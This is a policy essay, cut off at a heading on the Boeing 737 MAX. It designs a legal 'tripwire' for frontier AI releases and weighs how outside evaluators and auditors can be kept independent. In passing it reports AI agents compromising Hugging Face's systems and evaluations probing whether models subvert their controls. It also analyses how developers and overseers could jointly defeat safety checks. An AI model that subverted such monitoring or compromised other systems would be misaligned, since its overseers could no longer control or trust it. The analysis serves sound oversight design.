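1. This clause covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counted across all sites and earlier versions, and any smaller model that two of the monitor, the auditor and the regulator name.
2. A developer may release a covered model only while it has permission. It has permission when the public log contains the developer's and the outside evaluator's current test reports and neither records a complete attack.
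3. Permission ends at midnight on the day the log records a complete attack, or on the day the developer's report or the evaluator's access to the model becomes seven days late. No official has to act. Services already running may continue.
4. The regulator must publish a notice within five days. If it does not, the auditor must. A late notice does not extend permission.
5. Permission returns when any two of the monitor, the auditor and the regulator certify, after an outside test, that new safeguards stop the attack.
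6. Any three of the four parties, including the developer, may restore permission for 30 days. They must sign and publish their reasons.
7. The developer may have a hearing within seven days. Permission stays off until the hearing panel finds that the measurement was wrong.
8. A developer that releases a model without permission owes twice the revenue the model earns. No company may rent it computing to serve that release. If the attorney general has not sued within 30 days, any resident may do so and keep a tenth of the penalty.
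9. The parties must review the test every year. If they have not renewed or replaced it after two years, every release needs a separate outside review until they do.

Suppose the evaluator's report records one complete attack, but the regulator wants the release to go ahead. Permission ends at midnight even if the regulator doesn't read the report. If the regulator doesn't publish a notice, the auditor publishes one on the sixth day. The regulator needs the agreement of the developer and one more party to restore permission, and all three parties' names and reasons become public. Weakening the test would require changing the rule, which takes three signatures and 90 days' notice.

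A regulator that dislikes the developer can refuse to certify its new safeguards, but the monitor and the auditor can certify them without it. If the regulator refuses to discuss a new test, the fallback slows releases but doesn't ban them, and the other three parties can adopt a replacement test without its signature.

Enforcement is the hardest part to protect. If the developer releases the model anyway and the attorney general does not act, paragraph 8 relies on cloud companies and residents. The cloud rule does not stop a developer with its own data centres. Residents' suits have a precedent in the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue contractors who defraud the government and keep part of the money, although some federal judges doubt that such suits are constitutional. Paying the evaluator a share would give it a reason to find the model dangerous, so the clause should bar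 the evaluator from bringing these cases.

The regulator could also ask the legislature to repeal the clause, and no statute can prevent that. But the regulator would at least have to ask in public, while the log showed that the model had completed the attack.

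## Appointing, paying and protecting monitors and auditors

Under the model clause, a developer that wants its permission restored needs signatures from two of the monitor, the auditor and the regulator, in addition to its own. If the developer chose the monitor and the auditor, pays them and can dismiss them, it may already control both signatures. Having four signers protects a tripwire only if their interests are separate, which depends largely on their contracts.

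Developers and evaluators negotiated some of the first contracts for embedded evaluators in autumn 2026. In September, after OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has deadlines in December. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

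### Who selects the outsider

The developer chose the outside organizations in all of these arrangements. Anthropic picked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Letting the developer choose is quick, and a company will share secrets more readily with people it trusts. But the developer can also pass over anyone likely to cause trouble.

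The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but to stop a company from using them to exclude a known critic, a tripwire could require it to log each refusal with a reason that the auditor can check.

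A committee of independent directors could choose the auditor instead, as such committees have done for companies listed in the United States since 2002. This takes the decision away from the managers whose work the auditor examines, but the directors still answer to shareholders who would lose money if a release were late. A regulator could also appoint the auditor, but the two might then act as one party, especially if the official who made the appointment could end the auditor's career.

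If evaluators are chosen by lottery, no party can pick a lenient one. Suppose ten organisations are qualified and two of them are lenient. A developer that knows which two are lenient could always choose one of them, but a random draw would select a lenient evaluator only one time in five. If two evaluators are drawn, both would be lenient only one time in 45. Finding ten qualified organisations would be difficult, though. METR, probably the best known, has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models.

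### Who pays

Reviewers may judge more favorably when the party under review pays them, as the history of bond ratings suggests. Until about 1970, investors paid rating agencies to judge how likely a borrower was to repay. Moody's then began charging the borrowers, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

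In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated that highly that year. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some new securities, but the final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the Commission never adopted it.

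AI evaluators have mostly avoided direct fees. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but accepted free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

Other evaluators have closer ties to the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. They had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. An unfavourable evaluation could therefore cost Accenture much more than the evaluation contract.

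Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well be useful for safety, but Goodfire shouldn't hold an auditor's signature.

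Donations can replace fees, but they are hard to rely on, and the donors may own shares in the developers. A compulsory levy on all developers is more dependable. New York and Illinois are already set to charge large developers a share of the regulator's costs, so a legislature could add the cost of evaluators to that charge. Suppose each developer needs a team of six evaluators, each costing $500,000 a year. The team costs $3 million a year, which is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.006 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. If the levy is proportional to revenue, the smaller company pays less than its own team costs and the larger one makes up the difference.

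### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

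They randomly divided 473 plants into a group of 240 that kept the old system and a group of 233 that got the new one. The new system made several changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which did not depend on the findings.
- Independent technical staff visited a random fifth of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
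- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Independent staff also measured pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the independent staff found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors made them up.

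Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new system, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

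Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Back-checks do seem to need a serious penalty behind them. If checkers repeat a fifth of all audits, one false report has an 80 percent chance of escaping a back-check, and ten have about an 11 percent chance of all escaping. To be deterred, an auditor who expects $1 million of future business from one false report would have to risk losing more than $5 million if a back-check exposed it.

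Factory inspectors in Gujarat had hundreds of plants to check, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the people able to check an evaluator may be her former colleagues. The inspectors also had standard instruments, and measuring particles in a chimney is far more settled than measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. The Gujarat method should transfer best to narrow tests with a fixed procedure, such as the 60 attempts in the cyberattack rule. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the rounds or reread their transcripts.

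### What the outsider may see

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage is cheap and exposes few secrets, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that it could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models that only the company's staff use. Other dangers depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs.

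According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk teams. The company also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

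Even with this access, assessors can learn only so much in the time they have. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is about half a year's work for one person, and Anthropic has thousands of employees.

OpenAI gives its assessors narrower access. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw written reasoning. It can also examine selected tests and past transcripts, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run so far with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them,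 according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Several researchers objected that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

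Narrow access is adequate for a test that has already been specified. Testing for the cyberattack rule requires only the model, with its refusals switched off, and enough computing power for 60 attempts. But an evaluator with that access would never hear about an unscheduled test that the developer ran and kept quiet, and logs and chip records would not fill that gap. Finding out about such a test probably requires hearing ordinary conversations among staff, including on Slack.

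### What the outsider may publish

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed report could help a rival or an attacker, but they also have an incentive to hide bad news. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication, citing concerns about trade secrets.

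Anthropic announced two days later that it could not veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Giving auditors deeper access seems to bring more redaction. For a review in October, METR saw only Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Anthropic could veto or redact anything, but removed nothing. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more of the company's data, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR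 could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it could not discuss.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce contain two unusual restrictions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it delay publication of an awkward fact, though Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but still part of the developer's wider organisation.

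Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators' evidence matters more than their conclusions. She points out that companies make few safety claims precise enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can try the same measurements on their own models, and outside scientists can dispute the conclusions. People can also tell a careful evaluator from one that is friendly to the company. She accepts that redactions and limited staff will keep the published evidence incomplete, and that METR did not publish its prompts or code for its Hugging Face investigation.

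A tripwire needs little public disclosure to work. The public log has to show which version of the model the evaluator tested, when, and whether the result reached the threshold. Developers should not be allowed to redact these facts, even for an internal model, because together they reveal almost nothing about how the model works. The evaluator should also log a sealed commitment to its complete report before the developer sees the draft, so the auditor can check what the developer removed.

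### Who can dismiss the outsider, or punish those who talk to it

A developer can get rid of an evaluator by not renewing a short contract. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so OpenAI will settle them at about the time Transluce is writing its report. Short pilots make sense while both sides are learning, but a tripwire needs longer terms. If the evaluator served a single fixed term of, say, three years, it would not have to worry about renewal.

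Dismissing an evaluator during its term should require a signature from someone other than the developer. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. The departing auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. A departing evaluator should be able to put the same kind of letter in the transparency log.

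Employees need protection too, because evaluators depend on what employees tell them. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed researchers over allegations that they shared information with METR, and that the researchers denied the allegations. Whether or not the allegations are true, other employees have probably become more careful about what they tell outsiders. METR is now one of OpenAI's own assessors, and its staff may find it harder to talk with those employees.

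The law doesn't clearly cover this situation. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety when they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people it protects. A legislature could add embedded evaluators. The developer could still discipline someone for passing on secrets unrelated to safety, but it would have to prove to an outside panel that this was the reason.

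Evaluators also face lawsuits and the loss of funding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A levy would largely solve the funding problem.

### Whether the outsider can stop anything

None of the autumn agreements, as the two sides have described them, lets an evaluator delay a training run or a release. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has said the committee can delay a release, but the committee would make that decision.

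Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give outsiders a place to work on site and access to documents, but bank examiners have more power. They work for an agency that can issue binding orders, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

There are decent arguments against giving an evaluator the same power. A small nonprofit would come under enormous pressure if its opinion could stop a product worth billions. Developers would show it less and fight harder over which organisation got the job. And if the evidence is as unsettled as Cotra believes, an evaluator might often be wrong.

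The model clause avoids most of this because the evaluator only reports a measurement, and the law determines whether a release must stop. But the pressure then shifts to the measurement, so the evaluator's pay and tenure matter even more.

### The autumn contracts against the minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions on 18 September, before either company had announced its main agreements.

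| The Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership, no other significant business with the developer, no pay that depends on findings | METR takes tokens but no money; Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire reportedly turned down a purchase |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in discussion | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
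| Publication, with time-limited redaction for a few critical interests | No veto over METR; redaction in set categories, on which METR may comment | Redaction of non-public information; no published Transluce results on internal-only models |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Not part of the announced METR terms | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR's access began as a voluntary commitment by Anthropic | Pilots of six weeks and four months; Transluce's next stage not finalised |
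| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records; no Slack |

Anthropic comes closer to meeting the conditions on access and publication, at least with METR. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides the clearer route to the board. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused, and the Forum's letter also calls for openness about access. Both companies meet the condition on numbers most easily, probably because they give up little by doing so.

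### How independent METR is

METR appears in both companies' programmes, and its independence is in dispute. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

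The financial argument is less direct. METR accepts tokens, which AI companies sell, and Gyges values them in the millions of dollars. METR also grew out of an organisation that received money from Coefficient Giving. That grant-maker's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where this money would end up but concedes that there is no proof.

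METR's defenders can cite its published reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its argument about automated research. It then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A captured evaluator would be very unlikely to write such criticism while Anthropic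 could still veto publication.

This record shows that METR can criticise Anthropic, but not that Anthropic has to listen. It also comes from a period when METR's conclusions didn't stop anything, so Anthropic had little reason to push back. A close judgement with a large sum of money at stake is a harder test, and one has already come up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

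When the evidence is that ambiguous, an evaluator could honestly reach either conclusion, and friendship or gratitude might influence the choice without anyone noticing. Conflict rules reduce this problem. Apollo Research, for example, excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. A tripwire's rules could also cover close personal relationships and recent employment, although strict rules might leave few qualified people in such a small field. Pairing METR with an organisation from another country or profession is probably more practical.

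### Four ways to organise the market

A legislature that wanted to replace these private contracts could build on four existing ideas.

Under the Frontier Act, the House bill on federal oversight, the government would license private organisations to check developers and could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. This would bring in skills and staff that the government lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the Act, stronger in some places and weaker in others. He is not sure it would be better than no law, because it would override so many state laws.

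Licensing alone doesn't stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier. European makers of medical devices choose and pay a certifier that a government has approved. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, regularly approved the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so the company had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. Licensed verifiers would need to be assigned by lottery and to visit unannounced.

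Mandatory insurance would give the job of monitoring to an insurer, which loses money if a disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for mandatory insurance together with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. A developer could not operate without cover, so an insurer could stop a release by refusing it. American boiler insurers did similar work in the nineteenth century, sending inspectors to factories and refusing to cover dangerous equipment.

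The worst disasters would cause more damage than any company can pay for. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer and its insurer have $20 billion between them, they can lose only that much, so their own expected loss is $2 million. They would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on preventing the disaster.

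Weil proposes raising the damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If the same system also had a 1 in 10 chance of a minor accident, an extra $10 billion in damages for that accident would restore the missing $1 billion. This works only if warning accidents usually come before the catastrophe. Insurers would also have few past losses on which to base prices, and they might compete for customers by asking fewer questions.

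Pooled funding with a stop authority comes closest to bank supervision. All developers pay into one fund, and a body with guaranteed funding places evaluators in each company and can order a stop. This removes the conflict of interest over pay and lets the body act on its findings immediately. But it also concentrates power in one organisation, making it the obvious target for anyone who wants to weaken or abuse the system. Under the design goal, the body could hold only one of the four keys, so any stop longer than 72 hours would need a second signature or a trigger in the log.

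*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) deals mainly with how thorough an audit is, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system, much like the outside evaluations companies already commission. Level 4 is continuous and designed to hold up even if the developer is actively trying to deceive the auditor. Labeling audits by level would make it harder for a company to present a six-week pilot as a complete audit. A tripwire that has to work even when the developer is dishonest needs something close to level 4, which will be expensive and may not yet be achievable.

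They also want somebody to oversee the auditors. American accounting had no such overseer until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and is funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. Its inspectors re-examine a sample of completed audits, much as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

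| Model | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | What can stop a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from an approved list, unless the law says otherwise | Usually the developer | Withheld approval, if the law requires approval | Shopping for a lenient verifier |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer and the insurer | The developer, through premiums | Refusal of cover | Losses too large for anyone to pay |
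| Pooled fund with a stop authority | The fund | All developers | An order from the authority | Too much power in one body |
| Assurance levels with auditor oversight | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Nothing by itself | Describes an audit's quality without giving it force |

These models work fairly well together. The fund can pay licensed verifiers, the oversight body can inspect their work, and an insurer can require a given assurance level before it offers cover. The fund and the lottery seem most valuable because they correspond to the changes that researchers have tested in Gujarat. Insurance is a useful additional check for moderate harms, but nobody should rely on it for the largest ones.

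### Terms for the cyberattack rule's evaluator

The following terms would suit the outside evaluator in the cyberattack rule. The numbers are again illustrative.

- Selection. An oversight body keeps a list of qualified organisations and draws two by lot, one as evaluator and one as its substitute. The developer may object to an individual on security grounds within ten days, and the auditor decides.
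- Pay. A levy on developers pays a fixed fee, whatever the result. Neither organisation may do other business with the developer during the term or for two years afterwards.
- Access. The evaluator gets the model, the raw transcripts and desks inside the company, and may talk privately to any employee about safety.
- Publication. The version, the date and the result go straight to the log. The developer has 14 days to request redactions in the rest of the report, and the auditor settles disputes.
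- Back-checks. A third team repeats a random fifth of the rounds. An evaluator that has misreported a result loses its place on the list.
- Dismissal. The term is three years, without renewal. Ending it early takes signatures from the auditor and the regulator, and the evaluator may publish a letter in reply.
- Stopping. The evaluator cannot call a stop itself, but it can ask the monitor to call a 72-hour one while it investigates something the test doesn't cover.

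The levy and the protection for employees need legislation, but developers could adopt much of the rest now. OpenAI already has agreements with four assessors, so it could choose by lottery which of them examines the next model and have another repeat a fifth of the work. Anthropic could extend METR's access for a fixed period and give up the right to end it alone. Either step would be a small burden compared with a delayed release, and a company that refused both would have to explain why it wanted to keep control over its assessors.

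## How the parties can defeat the design together

A lottery, a levy and a fixed term make it harder for a developer to win over its assessors, but the design is meant to protect against only one defector at a time. Four parties can form eleven coalitions of two or more, and each coalition can do things that none of its members could do alone.

### What each coalition can do

The table applies the quorums, the log and the evaluator's terms from the cyberattack rule.

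| Coalition | What it can suppress | Who would still notice | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, monitor | Alerts, incidents and unscheduled tests | The evaluator, at the next scheduled test; the auditor, from bills | Chip-hours; gaps in the numbering of test runs |
| Developer, auditor | False reports, heavy redactions, unlisted chips | The monitor; the evaluator, whose result goes straight to the log | Sealed commitments, though the auditor could destroy its copies of the documents |
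| Developer, regulator | Notices, lawsuits and fines | Anyone who reads the log | A public record that permission has ended |
| Monitor with auditor or regulator | A stop, by certifying weak safeguards | The party left out; the evaluator | Two signatures and the outside test |
| Auditor, regulator | The same, and the evaluator, whom they can dismiss | The monitor; the dismissed evaluator | The same, and the evaluator's letter |
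| Developer, monitor, auditor | Any stop, by override or a change of rule | The regulator | Three names and their reasons |
| Developer, monitor, regulator | The same, and any penalty | The auditor | The same |
| Developer, auditor, regulator | The same, and the evaluator | The monitor, which can stop a release for only 72 hours | The same, and the monitor's alerts |
| Monitor, auditor, regulator | Any stop; they can also tighten the rule against the developer | The developer | The same |
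| All four | Anything that has not reached the log | Witnesses, employees, the evaluator, foreign agencies | Old tree heads; the chip owner's records |

Every lawful way to switch off the tripwire requires the help of two parties besides the developer. Parties colluding to do this would probably prefer a false reset to an override, because a reset looks routine and has no expiry date, while an override looks like a waiver and lapses after 30 days. Before any reset takes effect, the party left out should therefore be able to demand that a team chosen by lot repeat the outside test.

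Overrides and resets leave signatures, so parties that want to collude secretly have to corrupt the measurement instead. The outside evaluator holds none of the four keys, but it and the developer could together keep a dangerous score out of the log. The back-checks are the main obstacle. If the two made six or seven false reports in a year, the back-checks would miss all of the false reports only about a quarter of the time.

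### When silence is worth buying

The economist Jean Tirole gave the standard account of such deals in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal, such as an owner or a legislature, hires a supervisor to report on an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent would rather hide. She can't forge proof, but she can suppress it, and the agent will pay her to do so. To keep her honest, the principal must make reporting worth at least as much to her as the agent would pay for silence.

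With a tripwire, the developer is the agent and may need several people's silence. A bargain is possible when

G > (q₁P₁ + L₁) + (q₂P₂ + L₂) + …

Here G is what the developer gains from silence. For each of the others, q is the chance of getting caught, P is the penalty, and L is any reward that person gives up by not reporting. The right-hand side is the smallest total the others would accept.

Suppose a halt would cost the developer $2 billion, and an auditor who hides the result faces a 10 percent chance of a $50 million penalty. If the auditor gets no reward for reporting, a bribe only has to cover the expected penalty of $5 million. If the monitor and the regulator face the same risk, bribing all three would cost $15 million, less than 1 percent of what the developer would save by avoiding the halt. The penalty would have to be $20 billion to deter the auditor on its own, assuming the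 same chance of getting caught.

Regulators have imposed penalties of this size. The accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 over misconduct that included using stolen lists of planned inspections. The PCAOB (2022), the board that oversees American auditors, fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. That was its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case.

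Punishing the developer more heavily can make collusion more expensive to prevent. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) found that a heavier punishment for the manager under audit also raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. If the auditor's silence is already worth $2 billion to the developer, a $1 billion fine for reaching the threshold would raise that value to $3 billion.

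A fine for hiding the result discourages concealment, because the developer risks it only by staying silent. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, a $4 billion fine would reduce the expected gain from concealment by $400 million. Penalties should therefore apply to concealment, never to the dangerous score itself.

A cheaper response also helps. If freezing one release costs $100 million, three parties who each face an even chance of losing $70 million would together want $105 million, which is more than the freeze costs, so the bargain fails. All of this assumes that the auditor is reasonably hard to corrupt. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) showed that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, no matter how stiff the sanctions are.

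### Two auditors who cannot trust each other

A second auditor can make lying riskier for the first, even if both are equally corruptible. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the principal sends both auditors at once. If both lie, both keep their bribes. If only one lies, the honest auditor produces her evidence and collects a reward, while the liar keeps the bribe but suffers a penalty.

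With $2 billion at stake, the developer can offer each auditor at most $1 billion. If the reward and the penalty are both slightly above $1 billion, each auditor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. In this model, the principal pays nothing when both tell the truth. With only one auditor, keeping that auditor honest would take a reward of $2 billion.

The scheme fails if the auditors can talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they face the same situation repeatedly. Both problems are serious in a field with only a handful of evaluation groups and developers. A $1 billion penalty is also far more than a nonprofit with 35 employees could pay. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest punishments other than fines, such as disgrace or prison.

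Sending two auditors every time is expensive. Kofman and Lawarrée found that the principal can send the second auditor only sometimes, and raise the penalty to compensate, if the principal sometimes tells the second auditor that she is second and the developer can't tell whether she knows. This doesn't work if the auditors always know, or never know, which of them came first.

A second auditor who knows that the first has lied can count on a reward for exposing him. The developer has already paid one bribe and can't profitably offer her enough to stay silent. For the cyberattack rule, the oversight body could sometimes tell a checking team that it was repeating a finished round, without telling the developer when it had done so.

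An auditor who is offered a large reward for reporting wrongdoing can extort an innocent developer by threatening a false report. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*, concluded that an organisation may do best to allow some bribery but should never tolerate extortion. Extortion is worse because it penalises good behaviour, whereas a bribe at least costs the guilty something. A tripwire should pay a reward only after a separate team has reproduced the finding.

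Paying auditors mainly for catching offenders can also drive good auditors out of the market. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) modelled 50 private auditors and 50 AI companies that copy whichever strategies earn the most. Good auditing costs more than bad auditing, and companies can see which kind they face. Companies that face a good auditor may behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing. The market then fills with cheap auditors who detect nothing.

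Bova recommends paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that she missed something she should have found. This resembles the fixed fees and back-checks in Gujarat. The scheme works only if the government is able and willing to find the missed cases, so it doesn't protect against a coalition that includes the regulator. The benefits in the model were also weaker with about 10 AI companies instead of 50, and fewer than that are at the frontier.

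### How many people must keep the secret

A bribe buys one person's silence, but other people usually know the secret. If each of n insiders independently has a probability p of reporting it, the secret survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 insiders, that probability is 36 percent if each has a 2 percent chance of reporting, and about 0.5 percent if each has a 10 percent chance.

These odds affect both sides of the bargain. Suppose any report comes early enough to trigger the halt and expose the other three parties.

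| Chance that each of 50 insiders reports | Developer's expected gain | Minimum price of the other three | Bargain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $728 million | $95 million | Yes |
| 10% | $10 million | $149 million | No |

The bargain stops being possible once each insider's chance of speaking up is a little over 5 percent. Reaching that level is much more realistic than imposing a $20 billion penalty, and a safety rule can also increase the number of people who know. With only ten insiders, each with a 10 percent chance of speaking up, all would still stay silent 35 percent of the time, and the deal would again be worth making. Raw results should therefore go to many employees in several organisations. Anthropic shows its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, but this helps only with what is in the report.

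The formula fails when insiders follow one another's example. KPMG auditors at every level of seniority, for example, shared answers to internal training exams. Some changed a number in the exam's web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with less than 25 percent of the answers right. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), nobody reported the sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm investigated. When everyone takes part, having many insiders may be no safer than having few.

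### Collusion without a bargain

Many coalitions never make a deal. Five pressures can produce the same silence without a bribe:

- Shared staff and social circles. Evaluators are reluctant to embarrass friends and former colleagues, which is one reason METR's independence is in dispute.
- Future jobs. A monitor or official may want to work for the developer next year.
- Dependence for access. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may see less next time, and without access it has nothing to evaluate.
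- Shared beliefs. If everyone involved thinks a threshold is too strict, they can agree on a lenient reading in good faith.
- A state that wants its companies to win. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. They cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, so a long halt would hurt many other businesses.

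Making bribes more expensive doesn't stop the parties from defeating the tripwire together when no bribe is involved. Investigators also have no payment to trace, and often no one involved thinks there is anything to confess.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

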